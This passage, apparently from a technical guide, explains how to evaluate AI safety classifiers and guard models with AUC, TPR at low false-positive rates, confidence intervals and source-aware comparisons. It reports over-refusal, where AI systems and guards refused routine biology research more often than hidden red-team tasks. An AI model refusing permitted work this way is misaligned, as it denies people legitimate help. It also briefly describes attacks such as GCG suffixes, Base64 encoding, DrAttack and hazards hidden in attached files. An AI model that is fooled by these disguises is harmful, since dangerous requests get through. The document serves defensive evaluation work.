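Ties can make the chosen FPR unreachable. The saturated classifier from the discussion of ties gives so many prompts a score of exactly 1 that its FPR jumps from 0 to 5% and its TPR from 0 to 0.40. Its "TPR at 1% FPR" therefore depends on how the evaluator handles the gap between those two points.

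| Rule | Reported TPR | Actual FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Stay below the limit | 0 | 0 |
| Interpolate along a straight line | 0.08 | 1% on average, if the operator flags a random fifth of the prompts that score 1 |
| Use the first threshold that reaches the limit | 0.40 | 5% |

Only 2% of pairs are tied at a score of 1, so the rule for these ties can change the AUC by at most 0.01 in either direction, but it can put the TPR at 1% FPR anywhere from 0 to 0.40. Ties from low numerical precision are especially harmful here because they mostly occur where a strict threshold has to go. Verdicts have the same problem: Llama Guard's verdicts on the Taiwanese prompts had an FPR of 2.6%, and a customer who sees only the verdicts can lower it only by ignoring some of the flags. Reporting the FPR that the threshold achieved next to the TPR prevents most misunderstandings.

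### The partial AUC

An operator who hasn't settled on one limit can use the partial AUC, the area under the ROC curve between an FPR of 0 and an FPR of α. A perfect classifier has a partial AUC of α and random scores have α²/2 on average. These numbers are hard to read, so evaluators usually rescale them in one of two ways:

mean TPR = pAUC/α

standardised pAUC = ½ × (1 + (pAUC − α²/2)/(α − α²/2)).

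The standardised version is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect classifier, whatever the limit. In scikit-learn, `roc_auc_score` returns this version when the evaluator sets `max_fpr`. The table shows both versions for X and Y.

| Limit α | Mean TPR, X | Mean TPR, Y | Standardised, X | Standardised, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.400 | 0.050 | 0.698 | 0.523 |
| 10% | 0.768 | 0.350 | 0.878 | 0.658 |
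| 100% | 0.895 | 0.918 | 0.895 | 0.918 |

X has the higher partial AUC for every false-alarm limit up to about 50%. At a limit of 1%, its values of 0.400 and 0.698 are the same area normalised in two ways, so anyone reporting a partial AUC has to name the normalisation.

If the limit allows exactly *k* false alarms, the mean TPR equals the ordinary AUC computed against only the *k* highest-scoring benign prompts. In the ten-prompt example, the two highest benign scores are 0.70 and 0.40. Two of the four dangerous prompts score above 0.70 and three score above 0.40. The dangerous prompt therefore scores higher in 5 of the 8 pairs, so the mean TPR up to an FPR of one third is 5/8 = 0.625.

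The partial AUC can still mislead an operator who knows the highest FPR they can accept. Suppose classifier P catches no dangerous requests at FPRs below 0.5% and 90% of them at higher FPRs, while classifier Q catches 60% at every FPR up to 1%. The mean TPR over FPRs from 0 to 1% is 0.45 for P and 0.60 for Q, so Q has the higher partial AUC. But an operator who can accept an FPR of 1% should choose P, because it catches more dangerous requests at that rate.

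### Probes with AUCs above 0.96

The results for ShieldGemma and three other safety classifiers, given in the discussion of verdicts, come from an April 2026 study by Llorente-Saguer, mainly about probes. Llorente-Saguer tested whether one direction in a model's residual stream (the internal values that each layer reads and adds to) separates harmful prompts from benign ones.

The study covers 12 small models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. They come from four families, each with a base version, an instruction-tuned version and an "abliterated" version, altered to remove its refusals. Llorente-Saguer first removed the punctuation at the end of every prompt. In one source, all the harmful prompts ended in a full stop, while most ordinary benign prompts didn't, and final punctuation alone separated the two with an AUC above 0.99. He then fitted each direction on 100 harmful and 100 benign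 prompts, chose the layer on another 50 of each, and tested it on the same 670 harmful and 750 benign prompts used to test the safety classifiers.

Three of the methods used the labels:

- The mean difference is the direction from the average benign activation to the average harmful one.
- The soft-AUC method starts there and adjusts the direction to maximise a smooth version of the AUC. Each pair of a harmful and a benign prompt contributes σ(difference in score) instead of 0 or 1.
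- The angle method optimises the same quantity but uses the angle between the activation and the direction as the score.

| Method | AUC, average of 12 models | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Soft AUC | 0.982 | 0.797 |
| Mean difference | 0.975 | 0.706 |
| Angle | 0.962 | 0.607 |

The three methods have nearly the same AUC. At an FPR of 1%, however, the angle method misses 39% of the harmful prompts and the soft-AUC method misses 20%. Soft AUC and mean difference differ by 0.007 in AUC but by 0.091 in TPR at that FPR, which is 13 times as much.

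Small changes in AUC also came with large changes in TPR when Llorente-Saguer varied the setup. On the four instruction-tuned models, he read the activations at the last token, first from the bare prompt and then from the prompt in the model's chat format. The chat format raised the average AUC from 0.972 to 0.993 and the TPR from 0.693 to 0.908. In another test, he applied the mean-difference direction fitted on the base version of Gemma-3 to the instruction-tuned version. The AUC was 0.922, compared with 0.979 for the tuned model's own direction, and the TPR was 0.175, compared with 0.751. A developer who keeps an old probe after retraining the guarded model could therefore lose most of the probe's detections, though the other three families showed much smaller losses.

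The TPRs are less certain than the AUCs because each threshold depends on the seven or eight highest-scoring benign prompts. For the angle method on the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5, the 95% interval is 0.957 to 0.974 for the AUC and 0.334 to 0.703 for the TPR. Differences of a few points in TPR between two methods therefore mean little here.

The FPR also depends on which benign prompts the evaluator includes. When the benign prompts were ordinary instructions, ShieldGemma caught 80% to 95% of the harmful prompts at an FPR of 1%, depending on where the harmful prompts came from. When they were the 250 benign prompts that resemble harmful ones, it caught 15% to 31%. Llorente-Saguer recommends reporting the TPR at the lowest FPR that the benign data can support, and describing that data. His own prompts were single, clean messages in English, so the results don't show how the probes would perform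 on jailbreaks or long conversations.

### Detectors for prompt injection

In May 2026, Akinrele and Gowda found a case on real prompts that resembles X and Y. They trained detectors for jailbreaks and prompt injection on 694 prompts and tested them on several collections from other sources. One collection has 339 attacks and 339 harmless prompts that contain suspicious words such as "ignore" or "system". They repeated the training with three different splits of the data, and the table shows the averages. TF-IDF is a simple method based on word frequencies, and DeBERTa and RoBERTa are fine-tuned language models. The last detector combines RoBERTa with hand-written rules for signs of an attack, such as an attempt to override earlier instructions.

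| Detector | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | at 5% | at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 0.923 | 0.232 | 0.545 | 0.752 |
| DeBERTa | 0.878 | 0.352 | 0.600 | 0.643 |
| RoBERTa | 0.834 | 0.111 | 0.348 | 0.569 |
| RoBERTa with rules | 0.762 | 0.279 | 0.445 | 0.532 |

TF-IDF has the highest AUC, but DeBERTa catches more attacks at FPRs of 1% and 5%. Adding rules to RoBERTa lowers its AUC but more than doubles its TPR at 1% FPR. DeBERTa's advantage is uncertain because its TPR at 1% FPR had a standard deviation of 0.19 across the three splits, more than the 0.12 by which it beats TF-IDF. The evidence for adding rules is somewhat better because the combined detector's TPR varied much less, but it still comes from only three runs.

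Detection rates were low on a larger collection of 3,986 ordinary injection attempts and benign prompts. RoBERTa had an AUC of 0.840 and caught 10% of attacks at an FPR of 1%. None of the detectors Akinrele and Gowda trained caught more than 12%. LLM Guard, a ready-made safety toolkit they also tested, caught 33% at an FPR of 5% on this collection, but only 0.3% at the same FPR on the collection with harmless prompts that look suspicious.

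Their test set from the same sources as the training data contains only 40 benign prompts, so one false alarm gives an FPR of 2.5%. One combined detector had an average AUC of 0.91 on this set but a TPR of 0 at 1% FPR in all three splits. A 1% FPR allows no false alarms on a set this small, so one benign prompt at the top of the ranking is enough to cause this.

### How many benign prompts a low FPR requires

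A test with no false alarms doesn't prove that the FPR is zero. If the true FPR is *p*, the chance of seeing no false alarms in *n* independent benign prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest FPR that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, that limit is

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the rule of three, an evaluator who sees no false alarms in 3,000 benign prompts can be 95% confident that the FPR is below about 0.1%. Supporting a claim of 0.05% would take 6,000 prompts without a false alarm. No false alarms in 750 prompts, the number in Llorente-Saguer's test, would only put the FPR below 0.4%.

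If there are a few false alarms, the 3 in the formula becomes a larger number:

| False alarms | Number to divide by *n* | Upper limit with 3,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0.10% |
| 1 | 4.7 | 0.16% |
| 2 | 6.3 | 0.21% |
| 5 | 10.5 | 0.35% |
| 10 | 17.0 | 0.57% |

TWGuard's single false alarm on 532 safe prompts, for example, gives an estimate of 0.19% and an upper limit of about 0.9%.

The rule assumes that the benign prompts are a random sample of the traffic the classifier will see. Three thousand variations on a few dozen templates provide much less evidence than 3,000 unrelated requests. Sampling real traffic is often the easiest way to get benign prompts, because an evaluator can start by labelling only the prompts the classifier flags.

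### Setting the threshold on other data

If the evaluator chooses the threshold on the test set, the FPR there matches the limit by construction. It doesn't show what will happen on new prompts. Suppose the threshold is as low as it can be while flagging only *k* of *n* benign prompts. If there are no ties and new prompts come from the same source, the expected FPR on them is

(*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1).

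With no false alarms among 40 benign prompts, the expected FPR on new traffic is 1/41, or 2.4%. With 7 false alarms among 750, it is 1.07%, close to the intended 1%, but the actual FPR would be between about 0.5% and 1.8% in nine out of ten repetitions.

The evaluator should therefore set the threshold on separate benign prompts, freeze it, and report both the TPR and the FPR on the test set. Akinrele and Gowda did this for F1, but they read the TPRs at fixed FPRs from the test set's ROC curve, as Llorente-Saguer did. Those TPRs are useful for comparing rankings, but an operator who set the threshold in advance would get a somewhat different TPR and FPR.

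Real traffic can also differ from the data used to set the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues set two of their systems to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with AI. On production traffic, the systems flagged 0.073% and 0.038%. Their probe also flagged more benign scientific requests than the classifiers they compared it with, even though all of them flagged 0.1% of WildChat. Biologists and chemists could therefore get many more refusals than the overall rate suggests.

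The weights used to combine classifiers can fit the test set too closely, just as thresholds can. When Cunningham and colleagues combined pairs of classifiers, they chose the weights that let the fewest attacks through on the test set. The resulting bias is probably small for the combination of the probe and the small classifier, since equal weights worked almost as well. The bias could be large if dozens of settings were adjusted this way.

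### Hand's objection to the AUC

Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, argues that the AUC weights mistakes differently for different classifiers. He considers this a much more serious weakness than the known problem of crossing ROC curves.

Suppose a false alarm is *r* times as harmful as a missed dangerous prompt, and the test set has equal numbers of both classes. An operator minimising total harm lowers the threshold until the slope of the ROC curve falls below *r*, because beyond that point each extra percentage point of FPR adds fewer than *r* points of TPR. Each threshold on a curve like X's or Y's is therefore the best choice for some value of *r*.

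Hand showed that 1 minus the AUC is proportional to the average cost for an operator who always picks the best threshold, with the two costs scaled to add up to 1. But this is true only if *r* varies in a particular way, so that every test item is equally likely to have its score used as the threshold. The distribution of *r* then depends on the classifier's own scores. For X and Y, the AUC implies these costs:

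| Classifier | Cost of a false alarm, in missed prompts | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | 40.5% |
| X | 0.20 | 59.5% |
| Y | 10 | 5.5% |
| Y | 6.3 | 51.0% |
| Y | 0.024 | 43.5% |

The costs should depend on the operator's situation, which doesn't change with the choice of classifier. Hand's alternative, the H-measure, uses the same distribution of costs for every classifier. It averages the cost at the best thresholds and rescales the result so that a perfect classifier gets 1 and a useless one gets 0. In the manual for their R package hmeasure, Anagnostopoulos and Hand recommend that users without domain knowledge use a default distribution that takes a balanced view of the two costs. Users can also choose their own distribution.

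A balanced distribution doesn't help an operator with a strict limit on false alarms. If *c*, a false alarm's share of the two costs, *r*/(1 + *r*), has the symmetric density 6*c*(1 − *c*), then on a test set with equal classes H is 0.68 for X and 0.74 for Y. The H-measure therefore ranks Y above X, as the AUC does. To get a useful answer, the operator has to enter costs and a base rate that match the deployment.

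In 2011, Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri defended the AUC in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance* by dropping the assumption that the operator picks the best threshold. If the operator instead uses the score of a randomly chosen item as the threshold, regardless of the costs, and the costs follow the same uniform distribution for every classifier, the expected cost is again a linear function of the AUC. Hand and Till's formula for expected accuracy uses the same random threshold.

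This answers the charge of incoherence, but it doesn't make the AUC more useful at low FPRs. If an operator set Y's threshold at the score of a random item from a balanced test set, the FPR would be above 1% in 94.5% of cases.

A fixed limit on the FPR also implies a judgment about how much worse a missed request is than a false alarm. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, Y at an FPR of 15% does less total harm than X at 1% if a missed request is more than about 780 times as bad as a false alarm. For a request that could help someone build a biological weapon, many people would put the ratio far higher. An operator who still chooses X at 1% either values the convenience of ordinary users very highly or, more likely, can't refuse or review 15% of all traffic.

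## Comparing classifiers: sampling error and the make-up of the test set

If one classifier has an AUC of 0.93 and another has 0.90, the difference may be due to chance in which prompts ended up in the test set. A standard error measures this variation. The difference may also depend on where the prompts came from, how hard the benign ones are to classify and how many labels are wrong, none of which a standard error measures.

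### The standard error of an AUC

The 1982 paper in which Hanley and McNeil explained the AUC to radiologists also gives a formula for its standard error. If A is the AUC, *m* the number of dangerous prompts and *n* the number of benign ones, then

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (*m* − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (*n* − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (*mn*),

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A).

Q₁ approximates the chance that two random dangerous prompts both outscore the same benign one, and Q₂ the chance that one dangerous prompt outscores two random benign ones. The formula includes them because pairs that share a prompt aren't independent. A single benign prompt with a very high score can put dozens of pairs in the wrong order, so 1,000 pairs contain much less information than 1,000 independent comparisons would.

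For an AUC of 0.90, the formula gives these standard errors:

| Dangerous prompts | Benign prompts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 0.042 |
| 30 | 300 | 0.038 |
| 30 | 3,000 | 0.038 |
| 300 | 300 | 0.013 |

Adding 2,970 benign prompts barely reduces the standard error, while adding 270 of each kind cuts it by more than two thirds. This is because each dangerous prompt outscores some share of the benign ones, and the AUC is the average of these shares. More benign prompts make each share more precise, but with 30 dangerous prompts there are still only 30 shares to average. Dangerous prompts are usually harder to collect, so their number usually limits how precise the AUC estimate can be.

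An approximate 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the AUC to 1.96 above it. This approximation doesn't work well for very small test sets or for AUCs close to 1. For the ten prompts in the earlier example, the standard error is 0.138, so the interval would run from 0.58 to 1.13, even though an AUC can't exceed 1.

### A guard that seemed to rank biology tasks backwards

In August 2026, LatchBio, a company that makes software for biologists, tested Mistral AI's Shieldstral and five other guard models on 73 biology tasks, of which 33 were red-team tasks that a guard should flag and 40 were routine research. According to LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, Shieldstral had an AUC of 0.41 and its "score ordering is backwards". The post gives no standard error, but Hanley and McNeil's formula gives about 0.067, and a 95% interval of about 0.28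 to 0.54.

The interval includes 0.5, so Shieldstral could be ranking such tasks at random. If it were, an AUC at least this far from 0.5 would occur in about 19% of such tests. LatchBio's practical conclusion is better supported, because the interval does rule out a good ranking. No threshold would make Shieldstral useful on tasks like these.

LatchBio also reports a mean score of 0.072 for the routine tasks and 0.005 for the red-team tasks. Three routine tasks with scores near 1 would be enough to produce the higher mean, so the gap is weaker evidence of a reversal than it seems. A routine request for a *Salmonella* genome-engineering toolkit had the highest score of any task.

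The tasks come from a benchmark that LatchBio built with another company, American Wetware. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) describes the full set of 46 red-team and 61 routine tasks, which 14 experts wrote. The red-team tasks hide the hazard in attached data and avoid obvious warning words. In one, the user asks for help producing a protein, and only the attached sequence file reveals that it is a toxin. The routine tasks come from published research and often contain alarming words. In one, the user asks for peptides that bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles work on antivenoms.

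A classifier that reacts mostly to vocabulary should therefore score below 0.5 on this benchmark, and some evidence suggests that other systems do react this way. Wintermute and colleagues ran 16 combinations of AI models and agent software on the full benchmark, and nearly all of them refused routine tasks more often than red-team tasks. The two refusal rates correlated at 0.91, which suggests that the systems differ mainly in how strict they are, and much less in how well they tell the two kinds of task apart. These results make a real reversal in Shieldstral more plausible, but all 16 combinations worked on the same tasks, so they aren't 16 independent confirmations.

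The test was also unusual for a guard model. The benchmark was designed for agents that can open and analyse files. Guard models can't, so LatchBio pasted the files into the prompt. It gave Shieldstral an explicit biosecurity policy, ran each guard three times per task and took the majority verdict. LatchBio was right to count each task once, because three runs on one task give little information about how a guard would do on other tasks.

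The best of the six guards, Llama Guard 4, caught 25 of the 33 threats but refused 22 of the 40 routine tasks. Its balanced accuracy is 0.60, with a 95% interval of about 0.50 to 0.71, so with this few tasks even the best guard is hard to distinguish from guessing. Some of LatchBio's other figures are inconsistent. It reports an overall accuracy of about 28% for another guard, Nemotron, but Nemotron's reported rates of catching 9% of the threats and accepting 88% of the routine tasks imply an accuracy of 52%.

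Using the whole benchmark would not have settled whether Shieldstral's AUC differs from 0.5. With the same AUC on all 107 tasks, the interval would be 0.30 to 0.52. About 70 red-team and 84 routine tasks would be enough to exclude 0.5. Outside researchers can't easily repeat the test because only two example tasks are public and access to the rest is restricted for biosecurity reasons.

### Comparing two classifiers on the same prompts

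When two classifiers score the same prompts, their AUCs tend to rise and fall together, because a test set with several unusually tricky prompts lowers both. Combining their standard errors as if the AUCs were independent usually overstates the uncertainty of the difference.

A method published by Elizabeth DeLong and colleagues in 1988 takes the overlap into account. The evaluator calculates the share of benign prompts that each dangerous prompt outscores, and the share of dangerous prompts that outscore each benign prompt, counting ties as half. The AUC is the average of either set of shares, and the evaluator calculates the standard error from how much the shares vary. The method doesn't require any assumption about the distribution of scores.

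The table does this for the ten prompts and two classifiers. The first classifier is from the worked example, and the table uses its scores to label the prompts. The second is from the example of crossing ROC curves and ranks the benign prompt about ransomware highest.

| Prompt | First classifier | Second classifier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, 0.95 | 1.000 | 0.833 | 0.167 |
| Dangerous, 0.80 | 1.000 | 0.833 | 0.167 |
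| Dangerous, 0.60 | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.000 |
| Dangerous, 0.30 | 0.583 | 0.833 | −0.250 |
| Benign, 0.70 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.500 |
| Benign, 0.40 | 0.750 | 1.000 | −0.250 |
| Benign, 0.30 | 0.875 | 1.000 | −0.125 |
| Benign, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 | 1.000 each | 1.000 each | 0.000 each |

The differences average 0.021 over the four dangerous prompts and also over the six benign ones, which is the difference between the AUCs of 0.854 and 0.833. If s²_D and s²_B are the sample variances of the differences for dangerous and benign prompts, then

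SE² = s²_D/*m* + s²_B/*n* = 0.0388/4 + 0.0651/6 = 0.0205,

so the standard error of the difference is 0.143. Treating the two AUCs as independent would give 0.210. A difference of 0.021 is far too small to mean anything on ten prompts, but pairing the results still removes about a third of the standard error. For the same reduction without pairing, the evaluator would need about twice as many prompts.

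This method requires both classifiers' scores for every prompt. Published AUCs aren't enough, which is a good reason for evaluators to release the scores even when they have to keep the prompts secret.

### The bootstrap and related prompts

The bootstrap replaces the formula with repeated sampling. The evaluator draws a new test set of the same size from the original, with replacement, so some prompts appear more than once and others not at all. The evaluator does this a thousand or more times, computes the AUC on each set, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. To compare two classifiers, the evaluator computes both AUCs on each drawn set and records the difference. The method also works for metrics whose sampling error has no simple formula, such as average precision.

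Prosvirnin and colleagues used AUCs to measure how clearly language models represent danger internally, and computed intervals for them from up to 1,000 resamples of 313 dangerous and 320 benign prompts. Qwen3-8B had an AUC of 0.979 (interval 0.969 to 0.988), and Gemma 2 9B had 0.975 (0.965 to 0.984). Hanley and McNeil's formula gives nearly the same interval for Qwen3-8B, 0.968 to 0.990. The overlap between the two models' intervals doesn't prove that they are equally good. Because both were tested on the same prompts, comparing them requires an interval for the difference between their AUCs.

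All of these methods fail when the observed AUC is exactly 1. Every resample then also has an AUC of 1, and both formulas give a standard error of 0, even if the test had only five prompts of each kind.

A bigger practical problem is that many test sets contain variants of the same prompt. The harmful test prompts for *Reflex-Guard*, the fast guardrail built on text embeddings, include 800 that its developers made from 100 originals by translating them back and forth and replacing words with synonyms. If a classifier misses one original, it will probably miss most of its variants. When groups have *k* variants each and the results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of about

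1 + (*k* − 1)ρ.

With eight variants and a correlation of 0.8, the factor is 6.6, so the 800 prompts give about as much information as 121 unrelated ones. An evaluator who ignored the correlation would report a standard error that is too small by a factor of about 2.6.

The remedy is to resample whole groups. This function uses the `auc` function from the earlier discussion of ranks:

```python
import random

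def group_interval(groups, rounds=2000):
    # each group is a list of (score, label) pairs, 1 = dangerous
    results = []
    while len(results) < rounds:
        drawn = random.choices(groups, k=len(groups))
        scores, labels = zip(*[item for g in drawn for item in g])
        if 0 < sum(labels) < len(labels):
            results.append(auc(scores, labels))
    results.sort()
    return results[int(0.025 * rounds)], results[int(0.975 * rounds)]
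```

A prompt unrelated to any other forms a group of one. Groups can also contain both dangerous and benign prompts, as in Weidener and colleagues' benchmark on protein design. If a group's shared task raises all its scores, part of the effect cancels out when the evaluator compares dangerous prompts with benign ones. Resampling whole groups can then give a narrower interval than resampling single prompts.

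Whole datasets are groups too. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026), who works at Zenity, a company that sells security products for AI agents, trained probes to detect jailbreaks, prompt injection and harmful requests on 105,034 prompts from 17 datasets. When the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996. When Fomin held out one dataset at a time, trained on the others and pooled the results, the AUC was 0.912. DeLong's method gives a 95% interval of only 0.911 to 0.915 for the pooled AUC.

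The interval is so narrow because it only accounts for drawing different prompts from the same 17 datasets, and not for differences between datasets. At a threshold of 0.5, the probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in one held-out dataset and 42.8% in another. For a developer who wants to know how the probe would handle attacks from a new source, that spread is more informative than the interval.

### How pooling sources misleads

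Suppose an evaluator combines prompts from two sources. Source A, a collection of ordinary chats, has 90 benign and 10 dangerous prompts. Source B, a collection of attacks, has 10 benign and 90 dangerous prompts. A classifier detects the style of source B and scores every prompt from it above every prompt from source A, but within each source its scores are random.

| Dangerous prompt from | Benign prompt from | Pairs | AUC |
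|---|---|---|---|
| B | A | 8,100 | 1.00 |
| A | A | 900 | 0.50 |
| B | B | 900 | 0.50 |
| A | B | 100 | 0.00 |

The pooled AUC is (8,100 + 450 + 450 + 0)/10,000 = 0.90, even though the classifier can't detect danger at all. On new traffic from a single source, its AUC would be 0.50. A larger test set wouldn't reveal the problem. With a hundred times as many prompts from the same sources, the AUC would still be 0.90, with a much smaller standard error.

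Any pooled AUC is a weighted average of this kind. Kallus and Zhou (2019) prove this for groups of people in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*. Each AUC is weighted by the share of dangerous items that come from one group times the share of benign items that come from the other. Their formula leaves out ties, but it also works when ties get half credit, because the AUC is still a sum over pairs.

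In real collections, the weights can be even more lopsided than in the example. Six of Fomin's 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five only benign ones. Going by the dataset sizes he reports, only about 2% of the pairs in his pooled AUC compare two prompts from the same dataset. On the rest, a probe could score well by recognising which dataset each prompt came from.

The information a probe needs for this is available. Fomin trained another classifier on the same kind of activations to name a prompt's dataset, and it was right 89% of the time. Still, he doesn't claim that such shortcuts explain the drop from 0.996 to 0.912. Removing 14 features from a related probe that seemed to depend on particular datasets changed its AUC by only 0.001. Part of the drop may also come from the pooling. A separately trained probe scored each held-out dataset, and a score of 0.6 from one probe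 needn't mean the same as 0.6 from another.

### AUCs within and across sources

The remedy is to report the parts of the average separately. It comes from research on toxicity classifiers, which try to find abusive comments online. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, wanted to know whether such classifiers were unfair to comments that mention certain groups of people. For each group, they calculated three AUCs:

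- The subgroup AUC compares toxic and harmless comments that mention the group.
- The BPSN AUC ("background positive, subgroup negative") compares harmless comments that mention the group with toxic comments that don't. A low value means that the group's harmless comments tend to cause false alarms.
- The BNSP AUC ("background negative, subgroup positive") compares toxic comments that mention the group with harmless comments that don't. A low value means that the classifier tends to miss toxic comments about the group.

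They tested two versions of a classifier from Google's Perspective API on 77,000 simple sentences that they generated from templates. For sentences with the word "homosexual", the results were:

| Version | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.98 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Later, trained to reduce bias | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

The original version separated toxic from harmless sentences almost perfectly when both contained the word. But more often than not, it scored harmless sentences with the word above toxic sentences without it, so no single threshold could work both for sentences with the word and for sentences without it. This is the reverse of the example with sources A and B, where the AUCs within each source are bad and the largest cross-source AUC is perfect.

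Even good values for all three AUCs don't guarantee equal treatment. Borkan and colleagues also compared harmless sentences with each other and found that, in the later version, those with the word "homosexual" still scored higher than the others in about 95% of pairs. A safety classifier could similarly score harmless biology questions above other harmless requests. All three AUCs might be close to 1, yet if the operator lowered the threshold to catch more attacks, most of the new false alarms would affect biologists.

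*HateXplain* (2020), a benchmark for hate speech, adopted the three AUCs and combined the results for ten communities. Kallus and Zhou applied similar cross-group AUCs to a score they built from data on criminal defendants. The ordinary AUC was slightly higher among Black defendants (0.74) than among white defendants (0.70). But a Black defendant who didn't reoffend ranked as safer than a white defendant who reoffended violently in only 60% of pairs, compared with 81% when the races were reversed.

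For safety classifiers, the groups can be datasets, topics or languages. The main difficulty is that a dataset with only one label has no within-source AUC. In October 2026, *Prompted to Discriminate*, also from Zenity, therefore ranked the malicious prompts from each dataset against one shared pool of benign prompts. This gives an AUC for nine datasets, although only four contain both labels. The shared pool makes the nine results easier to compare, but a probe can still get a high AUC by recognising a dataset's style. It's safer to collect benign prompts that match the style and topic of each attack dataset.

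Averages over datasets can also hide large changes. The same study added a short instruction to each prompt before reading the probe. An instruction to read the message carefully barely changed the average AUC on one model, because gains on two datasets offset a fall from 0.83 to 0.63 on a third.

### Easy and hard benign prompts

The choice of benign prompts can change the AUC as much as the choice of classifier. Suppose a classifier has an AUC of 0.999 against easy benign prompts, such as requests for recipes, and 0.75 against look-alikes, such as questions about how police trace ransomware payments. If *h* is the share of look-alikes among the benign prompts, the overall AUC is

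(1 − *h*) × 0.999 + *h* × 0.75.

| Share of look-alikes | AUC |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.999 |
| 10% | 0.974 |
| 50% | 0.875 |
| 90% | 0.775 |

The classifier is the same in every row. A developer could raise the number by adding recipes, and a critic could lower it by adding look-alikes, without changing any of the dangerous prompts.

Several test sets now provide hard benign prompts. Marshall and colleagues list some built to study over-refusal, when a model rejects harmless requests. FORTRESS, for example, pairs adversarial prompts with benign counterparts. In OR-Bench's comparison of 32 language models, those that blocked more toxic prompts also tended to reject more harmless ones.

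An AUC against a sample of ordinary traffic measures how well the classifier separates attacks from typical requests, most of which are nothing like an attack. An AUC against look-alikes measures how well it separates attacks from the harmless requests that resemble them, such as those from security researchers, biologists and novelists. Neither is the "true" AUC, and reporting both separately avoids having to justify a particular mix of ordinary and look-alike requests.

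*Reflex-Guard*, from August 2026, shows how much an AUC can depend on the benign prompts. It reports an AUC of 0.990 on what it calls in-distribution data. All 15,000 benign prompts come from AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions, and the harmful prompts come from four other sources, so every pair in the AUC compares prompts from different sources. The paper describes a test set of 2,568 harmful prompts, including 800 variants of harmful queries in Bengali. If the AUC comes from this set and the benign prompts are in English, a classifier that only detected whether a prompt was in Bengali would get an AUC of 0.66.

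The developers also tested three kinds of attack that they considered out of distribution, but reported only the share that the guard caught.

| Attack | Prompts | Caught at a threshold of 0.25 | Caught at 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (adds a meaningless suffix) | 60 | 100% | 100% |
| Base64 (encodes the request) | 100 | 100% | 100% |
| DrAttack (hides the request in a harmless-looking structure) | 60 | 0% | 100% |

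The apparent complete failure to generalise to DrAttack may be mostly a problem with the threshold. According to the paper, 99% of the benign test prompts scored below 0.0087, while the DrAttack prompts mostly scored between 0.019 and 0.023. If these figures are right, nearly every DrAttack prompt outscored at least 99% of the benign ones, which gives an AUC of about 0.99. Computing the AUC for each attack would have made this obvious.

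The paper's numbers are inconsistent. A guard with a threshold of 0.03 can't catch prompts that score 0.023. The highest benign score was reportedly 0.027, so the guard should have had no false alarms at a threshold of 0.25, yet its reported precision there was 0.952. The test would have to be rerun before anyone relied on these results. Even if the ranking is as good as it seems, it only shows that DrAttack prompts differ from ordinary instructions. DrAttack often disguises a request as research or education, so real requests from researchers and teachers could get the same scores.

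### Wrong labels

Wrong labels limit the AUC that even a perfect classifier can reach. Suppose 10 of 100 prompts labelled dangerous are really benign, and 20 of 1,000 prompts labelled benign are really dangerous. A perfect classifier scores every truly dangerous prompt above every truly benign one. If *a* and *b* are the shares of wrong labels in the two classes and the errors are random, its measured AUC is

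1 − (*a* + *b*)/2 = 1 − (0.10 + 0.02)/2 = 0.94.

Random errors multiply an imperfect classifier's Somers' D by 1 − *a* − *b*, which is 0.88 here, so they also shrink the differences between classifiers.

Label errors do much more damage at a strict false-alarm limit. An FPR of 1% allows ten false alarms, and for the perfect classifier all ten are dangerous prompts mislabeled as safe. When it reaches that limit, it has flagged only about half of the truly dangerous prompts, so its measured TPR is about 45%.

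Labeling errors are rarely random. Annotators mostly disagree about borderline prompts, and a perfect classifier would also give those prompts middling scores. If all the wrong labels belonged to the most borderline prompts, the perfect classifier's AUC would be 1 − *ab* = 0.998. A classifier can also exceed the limit for random errors by learning the annotators' mistakes, which is easy if its training labels came from the same people. When two classifiers score 0.94 and 0.96 on such a test set, the one with 0.96 may only be better at imitating the annotators' mistakes.

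The most useful labels to check are those of the highest-scoring benign prompts and the lowest-scoring dangerous ones. When comparing two classifiers, the evaluator should select these prompts from both rankings and hide the scores from the people checking the labels. Correcting only the labels that one classifier disagrees with would give that classifier an unfair advantage.
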